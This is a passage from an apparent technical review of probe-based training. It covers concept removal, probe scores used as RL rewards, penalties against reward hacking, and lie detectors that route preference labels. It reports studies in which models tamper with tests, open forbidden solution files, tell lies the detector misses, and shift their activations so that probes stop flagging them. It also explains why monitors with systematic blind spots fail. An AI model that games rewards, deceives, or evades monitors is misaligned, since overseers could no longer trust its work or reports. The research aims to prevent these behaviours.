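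Other researchers accepted the criticism and tried to fix the methods. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, fit a concept probe and a task probe together and require their directions to be perpendicular. In the profession example, each probe trained alone would tilt towards the other's feature. Under the constraint, the two directions must turn together, so a tilt that improves one probe's fit worsens the other's, and the best joint fit leaves both untilted. The method reportedly identified the right features better than earlier ones on two image datasets and MultiNLI. It is less suited to networks that store the two concepts along directions that aren't perpendicular.

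Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extend LEACE with SPLICE, a method that hides the concept from linear probes without changing the covariance between the activations and the task label. They tested it by measuring how strongly Llama models rely on a profession's stereotype, or on its actual grammatical gender (as in "waitress"), when choosing between "he" and "she". In Llama 3 8B, one unit of the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. LEACE cut this to 0.88 and SPLICE to 0.82. For the grammatical gender score, the multiplier fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE, but only to 13.43 with SPLICE. In two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised the grammatical gender multiplier above its original value, so it can distort the task information as well as protect it. It also sometimes fails in middle layers.

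SPLICE leaves the tilt in place. In the profession example, the difference between the average man and the average woman also lies along (1, 3), so LEACE makes the same edit as INLP did and the new profession feature is again 0.9m − 0.3g. SPLICE gives 1.125m − 0.375g, which is the same feature multiplied by 1.25, so the new male engineer is still classified as a teacher. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. During training the later layers keep adapting, so protecting the task covariance may help less than it does in a frozen model. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) still uses the constraint, as part of a more general framework.

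### Alternatives to a probe

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking any removal method on a clean classifier, which should stay clean. They also suggest replacing the probe with counterfactual data, meaning pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and nothing else. People can write these pairs, or rules can generate them. Training then penalises any difference between the two activations, for example with

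λ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²

The two new engineers form such a pair. Their activations are (1, 4) and (1, −4), so the difference is (0, 8), and the penalty acts only on the gender feature. The pair already separates the two features, so no probe is needed to tell them apart. Such pairs are hard to get because they must vary every aspect of the concept that the network could pick up, and for concepts such as an author's race, nobody knows exactly which words to change.

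They also suggest constraining the predictions instead of the activations, for instance by requiring similar error rates for men and women. If the goal is fair decisions, this targets it directly, and developers can check the constraint without a probe.

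## Using a probe's score as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use a probe without directly optimizing the activations the probe reads. The model writes several answers, the probe scores each one, and training makes the low-scoring answers more probable. This changes what the model writes, and one term of the gradient largely determines whether it also changes how the model represents a given answer.

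### Two terms in the gradient

Fix a prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y. The answer earns a task reward R(y) and gets a score s(y) from the probe. Training tries to maximise the average of R − λs over the model's own answers:

J = Σ π(y) [R(y) − λs(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. The model's weights determine π, and they may affect s as well, so the product rule gives two terms. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, which turns both terms into averages (written E) over answers that the model samples:

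∇J = E[(R − λs) ∇log π(y)] − λ E[∇s(y)]

The first term, the policy gradient, makes each sampled answer more or less probable depending on its reward. The second term lowers the score of a given answer. For a linear probe, it propagates back through w into h, as the gradient of a penalty in the loss does.

If the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, s depends only on the text, so the second term is zero and the policy gradient is the whole gradient. If the probe reads the model in training, the second term can be nonzero, but standard reinforcement learning software treats the reward as a fixed number and leaves the term out. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that even without the term, the same answer can get a different score after the next update, because the policy gradient changes the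 weights that compute h.

Consider a model that can only cheat or make an honest attempt, and cheats with probability p = σ(θ). The slope of the first term with respect to θ is

p(1 − p) [(R_cheat − R_honest) − λ(s_cheat − s_honest)]

Cheating becomes rarer only if λ times the gap in probe scores between cheating and honest attempts exceeds the gap in their rewards. Suppose cheating always earns 1, honest attempts earn 0.35 on average, and the probe scores cheating at 0.9 and honest attempts at 0.1. Then λ must be above 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81. If the probe's score for cheating later drops to 0.5, λ must be above about 1.6.

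GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a probe penalty affects training only through differences between those answers' scores. When a frozen probe is part of the loss, a model can lower the penalty by shifting all its activations against w. Under GRPO, this shift gives no advantage because it lowers every answer's score by the same amount. The penalty also provides no training signal when all the answers get the same score.

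### Selecting less sycophantic feedback

Papadatos and Freedman tested an early, mild version of this idea, aiming to reduce sycophancy in feedback on poems. They applied the probe to UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, and used OpenChat-3.5 to write the answers. They fitted the probe to labelled answers from four datasets and removed its sigmoid, so the score S was positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others.

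They generated 32 answers for each poem in a calibration set and chose the λ at which λS varied three-quarters as much as R, on average. For example, if the standard deviation was typically 2 for the rewards and 5 for the scores, λ would be 0.75 × 2/5 = 0.3. The original reward therefore still determined most choices.

To measure sycophancy, they asked for feedback on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback in each of the last two cases was more positive than in the first. The positivity gap is the share of poems that got more positive feedback when the user claimed to like them, minus the share that did when the user claimed to dislike them. It is near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that always follows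 it.

Papadatos and Freedman picked the best of N answers. As N rose to 32, the gap grew when they used the original reward and shrank when they used R − λS.

This result is weak evidence of what happens under training. Picking one of 32 samples can make an answer at most 32 times as probable, so it rarely selects an answer the model would almost never write. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection hundreds of times, and each round starts from a model already changed by earlier rounds. Papadatos and Freedman also left the tradeoff between reducing sycophancy and preserving answer quality to later work.

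### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained the language model itself, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B-IT, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers and to correct the ones it made. They fitted the probes on examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

The system uses four probes. A localisation probe finds the spans of text that contain a checkable claim. A classification probe, which had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data, then estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is above 0.7, the system prompts the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct the claim. One reward probe scores the retractions and another scores the corrections.

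The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Garbled text therefore gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40. Training lasted 360 steps. The reward probes always read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the second gradient term was zero.

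The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, or false claims, than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 come from inserting the retractions and corrections while the model is still writing its answer, which makes its later claims more accurate. The remaining 13 come from false claims that the model directly retracted or corrected.

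An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already had about 31% fewer hallucinations. The remaining reduction of about 27 percentage points came from the training and from choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections, though the choosing helped only slightly. The monitoring missed 44% of the trained model's false claims. Of the claims it caught, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

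Making fewer claims explains little of the reduction in false claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6. With corrections, the trained model made 59.1, or 7% fewer. It scored within about one point of the original on ten standard benchmarks, except for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

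Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its fact-checking would affect both the rewards and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked after training. They used the probes to choose among 32 candidate corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The chosen corrections succeeded about equally often with both sets of activations. This test used a single seed, and they acknowledge that further optimisation could change the result. They interpret the result as showing that learning to correct claims was easier for the model than evading the probe.

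### Penalising reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. In programming, the reward usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests, so a model that can tamper with the tests can earn the reward without solving the problem. A probe penalty here has to counteract a reward for the unwanted behaviour, which makes this a harder test than rewarding corrections.

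*Steering RL Training* (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, medium and hard programming problems with a loophole. If an answer defined its own version of the function that runs the tests, that version replaced the real one. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems.

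The researchers then fitted a linear probe to hacking and honest answers from a held-out part of the same dataset. Whenever the probe flagged an answer during training, they subtracted from its reward as much as a correct solution would earn. No gradient passed through the probe. All three penalised runs ended with 0% hacking, although the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse, as the model hacked in one of its three runs.

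Three runs is a small sample. If the model would eventually hack the reward in 60% of such runs, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no hacking in any of the three.

*hacktrace* provides more evidence, with 8 to 16 seeds per setting. The researchers let Qwen3-8B edit its code and the tests over up to three rounds, and told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Their probe averaged the eight highest token scores in the final round. They trained it to recognise attempts to cheat, including failed ones, because a failed attempt is also something that training should discourage. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the probe's score. The ranges in the table cover several training set-ups:

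| Penalty weight λ | Cheating, % of passing solutions | Honest passes, % of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91 | 5–8 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 23 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 29–32 |
| 10 | 1–5 | 27–31 |

The sharp drop between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 follows from the rewards. A successful cheat receives a reward of 1 − λs, and an honest failure receives about 0. If λ is below 1, cheating gets a higher reward than failing honestly, even when the probe's score s is at its maximum of 1. Most honest attempts fail, so this comparison comes up often. When the researchers kept training at λ = 1, cheating disappeared by steps 260–360, but at λ = 0.5 some cheating still got past the penalty.

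An attempt can pass honestly and still be incorrect. Under the strong penalties, only 16–17% of attempts both passed honestly and satisfied a hidden set of tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

The researchers also tried a detector that used only word frequencies in the finished files. Its AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and cheating returned, appearing in 46% of them. The activation probe, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of the cheats. So a detector that uses only text can fail sooner under this kind of pressure than one that uses activations, even when both start out accurate.

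### Advantage Modification

Both of those probes needed examples of cheating. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wanted a penalty that didn't need them. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations. In one pair, for example, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the second describes fixing it properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 such pairs to get a "shortcut" direction d. None of the sentences was about programming, but the direction separated hacking from other answers on programming problems with an AUC of 0.97.

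Their method, Advantage Modification, changes the rewards before GRPO compares them. It computes h·d for each answer and standardises the result within the group of answers to the same prompt. An answer with z = 1 is one standard deviation above its group's average. Answers with z below zero keep their reward, so the model gains nothing by pushing its score as low as possible. For the others, Wu and Tang tried an additive and a multiplicative penalty:

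r′ = r − αz

r′ = r · [1 − ασ(z)]

Wu and Tang describe taking h from the last token of the prompt, but that activation is the same for every answer to the prompt, so z would always be zero. They presumably used activations from the answers, as they did in their earlier analysis.

They trained four small models on programming problems with editable tests, using α = 2. They measured hacking with the tests still editable, and then measured how many problems the models solved when the tests were fixed. All figures are percentages:

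| Model | Hacking, no penalty | Hacking, additive | Hacking, multiplicative | Solved, no penalty | Solved, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 64.8 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 47.8 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 47.9 | 18.1 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 44.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 24.5 |

Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% when it trained without the loophole, so the multiplicative penalty recovered most of what hacking had cost it.

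The two penalties differ so much because only the multiplicative one grows with the reward. A successful hack earns 3.5, and an honest program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. At z = 1, the additive penalty reduces the hack's reward to 1.5, still three times the honest failure's. The multiplicative penalty reduces it to −1.6. At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty makes the reward negative for every positive z, because σ(z) is then above one half. At α = 1, it can shrink the reward but not make it negative, and Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0%.

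A drawback of standardising within the group is that the additive penalty weakens as hacking spreads. If a share f of the answers are hacks with the same score, and the honest answers all share a lower score, then each hack has z = √((1 − f)/f). This is 1 when half the answers are hacks but only 0.33 when 90% are. Both penalties vanish once every answer is an equally obvious hack. This kind of penalty should therefore be better at keeping hacking rare than at reversing it.

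Wu and Tang checked that ordinary reinforcement learning barely rotates the shortcut direction, with or without hacking. They report no such check for the penalised models, which still hacked in 15–25% of answers. These remaining hacks may have had low scores, or the direction may still have detected them but the penalty was too weak to prevent them.

### What happens when the gradient passes through the score

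Fel and colleagues compared the two versions of the gradient on the same task. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact value was in a file the model was told not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also earn the full reward by learning that pattern.

Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a standardised probe score from the reward. They tested three versions, reading the score from the model in training without using the score's gradient, from the same model using the gradient, or from a separate frozen model that processed the same text. All three suppressed the cheating within about ten updates, and honest success reached 96–98%. A penalty based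 on a random direction had no effect. Each result is an average over three seeds.

The second gradient term did not make the penalty work better on this task, but it made the original probe nearly useless as a monitor. With the term, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. Without it, or with the frozen model, the probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.87–0.90. New linear probes reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

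The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, though the models had never trained on these puzzles. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on the number game, it opened the file in 99%. The penalised models opened it in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly.

Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmful requests, where the probe supplied the entire reward. The probe read a frozen copy of the original model and measured harm along the difference between that copy's average activations for harmful and safe answers. They used the same two models as the Zurich and Tübingen group and also reran that group's method, which passes the gradient of a hinge penalty through a continually updated probe.

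| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradient through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

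These figures come from one seed per setting and depend on how Fel and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report. They took the least harmful checkpoint that still answered at least 80% of safe prompts and kept 95% of the original model's usefulness. The Mistral model answered exactly 80% of safe prompts, so some of its advantage in harmfulness came from refusing more.

The evidence about the probe is stronger, because they also changed the gradient alone. They started with a training loss whose gradient reached the model only through the probabilities of its words, then added the hinge penalty on its activations. This lowered the original probe's AUC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

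A frozen copy doesn't protect the quality of the text. With longer training, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also got low harm scores. A KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, but the reward didn't favour useful answers. In the number game, by contrast, the model had to reach the target to earn any reward.

### When the penalty fails

The clean result in *Steering RL Training* did not hold with a different probe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) again used Qwen3-4B and the same loophole, with ten seeds per setting and 400 steps. They fitted a more complex probe to data from outside the coding task. Most penalised runs still hacked, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

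The probe's training data probably explains much of the difference. Wong and colleagues instead fitted a probe to hacks from three unmonitored runs on the task itself. When they repeated those runs with a penalty based on this probe, the model did not hack in any of them. The penalty also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds. A developer can collect such examples only after seeing the model hack, so this solution is less useful for behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

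The same problem appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for detailed biographies and it learned to invent facts. The probe caught 68% of the fabrications in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The researchers then lowered the probe's cut-off, used easier prompts and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, but these changes reduced the hacking rate by only about 9 percentage points. Using a large language model as a judge eliminated nearly all of the hacking.

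#### Random and systematic errors

A probe's average accuracy is a poor predictor of whether its penalty will work. In the coding task, passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flagged attempt loses 3. If a monitor makes random errors 10% of the time, a hack that passes the tests earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts pass about 35% of the time, so they earn a higher average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

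Now suppose the monitor still catches 90% of hacks, but the 10% it misses are all of one kind. That kind earns the full 3.5, so training makes it more common until it dominates. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy, whose errors were random, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

The runs with out-of-domain probes fit this explanation. Hacking first spread through answers that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. The trained model's activations shifted only later, so that the probe gave the same text a lower score, although no gradient passed through the probe. This shift also occurred with the in-domain probe on the seven new seeds, where hacking stayed suppressed. The average shift there was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

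This conflicts somewhat with the results of Fel and colleagues, whose original probe lost only about a tenth of its accuracy without the gradient. One possible reason is that cheating disappeared within ten updates in their number game, so there was little left to penalize. But hacking also stayed low in the new seeds with the in-domain probe, which counts against that explanation. The models, probes and measures also differed, and neither group isolated the cause.

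#### How strong the penalty should be

Raising the penalty helps up to a point. Across the settings Wong and colleagues tried, hacking tended to be less common when the monitor supplied a larger share of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). The probe's readings also tended to shift more, though that correlation was much weaker. When they made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and weighted it at twice the reward for correctness, 40% of runs collapsed into writing only incorrect answers.

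They also tried screening, which drops flagged answers from the update without penalising them. Screening prevented the shift in the probe's readings, but in some runs the model still hacked, using answers the probe missed. In the 2025 experiments, penalties had prevented hacking more effectively than screening. The model learns nothing from an answer that screening removes, while a penalty makes similar answers less likely.

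#### Whether honesty can earn a reward

A penalty reduces the reward for hacking, but the model also needs to be able to earn reward by solving the problems. Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems without changing the loophole. On the hard set, where the original model solved 20% of the problems, it learned to hack in every unmonitored run. On an easier set, where the original model solved 49%, it learned to hack in only 60% of unmonitored runs, and hacking in those runs started about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a probe penalty.

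Wu and Tang found more direct evidence in unpenalised runs. Their models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then attempted honest solutions, and finally returned to cheating with a more effective method. The more tightly Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the sooner the models returned to cheating.

This fits Nanda's argument that an intervention works more easily when the model has an acceptable way to do its task. In the number game, an easy honest strategy earned the full reward, and every version of the probe penalty worked. On hard programming problems, a small model can earn very little reward honestly, so its best strategy is still a hack that the probe doesn't detect.

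#### Behaviour that no single answer shows

Fel and colleagues also found a case where adjusting rewards barely helped. Training OLMo 3, an open language model, with DPO on a particular set of preference pairs makes it more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user. Yet a language model judge labelled less than 1% of the replies in those pairs as sycophantic. Penalising individual replies by their probe score reduced sycophancy but also weakened everything else the data taught, which is about the same tradeoff as lowering the learning rate.

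The difference condition suggests why. A reward can discourage a trait only if some answers show more of it than others and the probe can tell which. If the trait comes from the dataset as a whole, as Fel and colleagues suspect, the scores of individual answers provide almost no signal for reducing it.

What did work was a penalty with a gradient inside the network. DPO trains on the margin by which the model prefers the chosen reply to the rejected one. Fel and colleagues penalised the extent to which this margin depended on a sycophancy direction v:

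λ · [(v·∇_h margin) (v·h)]²

The first factor measures how much the margin would change if h moved along v, and the second measures how far h already lies along v. The penalty can therefore fall if the model stops using the direction to prefer one reply over another, even if h still contains it. In OLMo 3 7B, the penalty kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level while preserving most of the other gains. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly.

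## Using a probe to label preference data

Training on human preferences can teach a model to lie. A labeller who can't tell that an answer is false may prefer it to an honest answer that admits a problem, and training then makes such lies more common. Experts would catch more lies, but their time is expensive. Cundy (2025) says in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that checking one coding transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars.

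Cundy and Gleave tested SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors), a way to ration expert labelling. A probe first scores every answer. Answers above a cut-off go to a costly labeller, who recognises lies and strongly prefers the truth. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who prefers the lies. They then train the model on the resulting preferences with DPO or GRPO.

The probe affects training only through the labels, but these labels favour lies the probe misses, and a model trained on them might learn which lies go undetected.

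### The dataset and the detector

For these experiments, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 synthetic conversations. Each one gives an AI assistant a role, some background notes (one of them sensitive) and a question from a user, followed by one truthful and one deceptive answer. The deceptive answers omit, fabricate or exaggerate something, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reuses the dataset to test other probes. In one conversation, a marketing assistant knows that a website is about to publish an article criticising the company's banner ads, and a junior designer asks how the new ads will be received. The truthful answer mentions the article, while the deceptive one predicts a warm reception.

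The detector was a linear probe on the activations of the original model, which was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in most experiments. Cundy and Gleave built it from 5% of the conversations, fitting the weights on 90% of these and setting the cut-off on the rest. They kept another 5% for the final evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 for preference training.

The probe's AUC was 0.993. To study weaker and stronger detectors, Cundy and Gleave used the same probe with different cut-offs. A cut-off that flagged about 0.1% of truthful answers caught roughly 68% of the lies, and one that flagged 1% caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% of the lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

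Under SOLiD, a false positive costs money but doesn't make the label wrong, because the costly labeller recognises that the answer is true. A detector that flagged everything would have a true positive rate of 100% and produce reliable labels, but the costly labeller would have to read every answer. So the true positive rate matters most for honesty, and the false positive rate matters most for cost.

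### What the labels reward

Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rewards. An undetected lie earns 2, a detected lie earns −1, and a truthful answer earns 1 whether or not the detector flags it. The labeller prefers the lie with probability σ(r_lie − r_truth), the Bradley–Terry formula usual in preference learning. This probability is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%, for an undetected lie and σ(−1 − 1), or about 12%, for a detected one.

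Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the second case. That would require a gap of about 3 between the rewards, which is the gap between an undetected and a detected lie, so the figure may be a mistake. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

Now suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share t of its lies. Its average reward for lying is

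2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns 1, so this model gains from lying only if t is below one third, and even a poor detector would deter it. But a model that can find the lies the detector misses earns 2 each time, so it gains from lying at any TPR below 100%. A model between these two extremes gains if the detector catches fewer than one third of its lies. If the detector catches 70% of the lies in the dataset, the model needs to tell lies that are caught less than half as often.

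The table applies these rewards to the 58,500 training pairs:

| TPR | Average reward for a random lie | Pairs where the labeller prefers the lie | Undetected lies in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.10 | 55% | 40,950 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 43% | 29,250 |
| 70% | −0.10 | 30% | 17,550 |
| 90% | −0.70 | 18% | 5,850 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 13% | 585 |

At a TPR of 70%, then, the labels favour honesty on average, yet the data still contain thousands of examples of lies that pay.

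### GRPO and DPO

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama for one pass on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference model for both DPO and GRPO. For DPO, they then trained the model directly on the preference pairs. For GRPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and used it to score the answers Llama wrote during training. They used GPT-4o to label whether the final models' answers were deceptive, and its labels matched human labels on 91 of 100 answers.

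With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with the detector's TPR. When it fell below roughly 70–75%, more than 85% of the model's answers were lies, and nearly all of those lies evaded the detector used in labelling. In one run with a TPR of 57%, 93 of 100 sampled answers were lies, compared with 8% in another run with a TPR of 95%. The original Llama lied in about 22% of its answers, so the procedure could make the model much more or much less honest, depending on the TPR.

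Under DPO, deception rose gradually as the TPR fell, with no such jump, and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs. Lies made up 15% of the sample from a DPO run at 82% TPR.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each question and each is rewarded separately, so the model gets direct feedback on which lies work. If all eight were lies and each had an independent 70% chance of detection, at least one would escape detection on 94% of questions. In DPO, the model trains on only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, both written in advance. It can learn how often lies win overall, but it gets little information about what the winning lies have in common.

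A model that learned only how often the labels favour lies would lie at about that rate. At a TPR of 82%, the rate is 23% (or 17% with the paper's 5%), not far from the 15% in the DPO sample. The gradual rise is also consistent with this explanation.

Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. DPO and GRPO started from the same pairs, but they differ in more than who writes the answers. Cundy and Gleave mention that DPO usually does somewhat worse than GRPO in ordinary post-training, and a method that optimises less effectively might also exploit a detector less effectively.

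Online preference optimisation would be a natural test of the exploration account. It keeps DPO's pairwise labels but applies them to fresh answers from the current model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places it between DPO and reinforcement learning, and notes that it is still limited by what the model produces. If the exploration account is right, models trained this way should evade detectors more than models trained with ordinary DPO. Wehner and Fritz used toxicity probes to choose preference pairs, but their experiment doesn't settle the question because Gemma wrote all of the replies before training began.

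### Why a more accurate detector helps

Exploration can't be the full explanation, because GRPO also explores when the detector is accurate. By the same calculation as above, eight lies would include at least one undetected lie on 57% of questions at a TPR of 90%. But the model benefits from these lies only if the reward model recognises them, and the reward model has fewer examples from which to learn what the detector misses as the detector becomes more accurate.

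Cundy and Gleave checked this with a second reward model, which they trained on the numerical rewards. These rewards reflected which lies in the training data had escaped detection, whereas the ordinary reward model was trained only on noisy preferences. Training with the second reward model led to deception at higher TPRs than training with the ordinary one. On new examples, the second model correctly identified about 70% of undetected lies when the TPR was around 60%, 55% at a TPR of 70%, 35% at 88%, and almost none near 100%.

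That is the expected direction, but the two changes differ greatly in size. Between TPRs of 88% and 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose by a little over half, while the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the first change alone caused the second. Reinforcement learning may amplify a small advantage, because once undetected lies earn slightly more than the truth on average, every update makes them more common. Nobody has confirmed that this happened here.

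The lies that escaped the detector were also less well hidden than the evasion rate suggests. Cundy and Gleave always scored answers with the original model's activations, so scores could fall only if the text changed. In the run at 57%, nearly all the answers scored below the cut-off, but many still scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower cut-off would have caught many of them, but with more false alarms. This makes sense because the labels depend only on which side of the cut-off an answer falls, so a lie just below it earns the same reward as one far below.

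### The effect of the KL penalty

The reference model was fairly honest, so the KL penalty discouraged lying, but the size of its effect depended on the detector. At a TPR of about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut deception under GRPO from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and at very low values they collapsed into a single repetitive template. At a TPR of about 91%, β made much less difference. For DPO, β had no significant effect, and in a test at a TPR of about 90% the deception rate stayed below 10% even at extremely low β.

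A rough calculation shows how much of this the penalty can explain. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model lies 22% of the time, as the original Llama did, and the reward model has learned the rewards exactly. With β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of an undetected lie relative to the truth by e², or about 7.4. It lies 40% of the time at a TPR of 68% and 16% of the time at a TPR of 91%. With β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best policy lies more than 99% of the time at either TPR.

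So a strong penalty can keep a model fairly honest even if the reward model identifies exactly which lies go undetected. The default penalty is too weak to do this, yet GRPO with the default penalty did produce honest models at high TPRs. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, but Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had not learned to recognise the few undetected lies. If they are right, honesty at a TPR of 90% depends partly on that failure, and a reward model that learns faster from few examples could make the trained model less honest.

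### Does it save expert labels?

On DolusChat, SOLiD has no clear advantage over checking answers at random. A random check catches any lie it lands on, so by the earlier calculation, random checking removes the incentive to lie once it covers more than a third of answers. Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies, and Cundy and Gleave calculate that for 120,000 answers, with a TPR of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, SOLiD needs about 54,600 costly labels, including those used to fit the detector. That is 46% of the answers, so labelling the same number at random would also remove the incentive to lie.

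SOLiD's advantage appears when lies are rare. If only 10% of answers are lies, it needs 40,680 costly labels, just over a third of the answers, and 30,000 of those are needed to find enough lies to fit the detector. But a detector fitted to about 300 examples can also reach a TPR of 80%, with a false positive rate of 5%, which reduces the total to 18,000 labels, or 15% of the answers. If that many answers were checked at random, the model would still gain from lying, whereas under SOLiD a random lie still gets an average reward of −0.4.

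A variant called SOLiD-Defer stops using the costly labeller once the detector is built and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it is true, so false alarms now affect the labels. If the detector catches every lie but also flags many truthful answers, the best policy is to tell the truth in a way that doesn't trigger it. In preliminary runs with GRPO, SOLiD-Defer gave results similar to SOLiD's up to a TPR of about 90%, but deception rose again above that. One model trained at 95% lied much more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest this could be because the false alarms revealed more about the detector.

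### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiments on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO called CISPO and did not test DPO. Because a fixed β lets some models drift further than others, they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15.

They again found that accurate detectors led to mostly honest models and inaccurate ones to more deception, although the change between the two was less abrupt. At a TPR of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% for the largest, which they trained only once. The decline with size was robust at TPRs of 80% and above. Qwen showed a similar but noisier trend.

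At TPRs up to 80%, larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies over honest answers, so the trend doesn't mean that larger models are worse at exploiting a detector. But larger models also started out more honest. By the judge's count, the smallest original models lied in around 80% of their answers and the largest in under 20%. In a regression across the runs, the reference model's rate of undetected lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for lies did. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect from a KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point. It also suggests that the same penalty would preserve lying in a model that started out deceptive.

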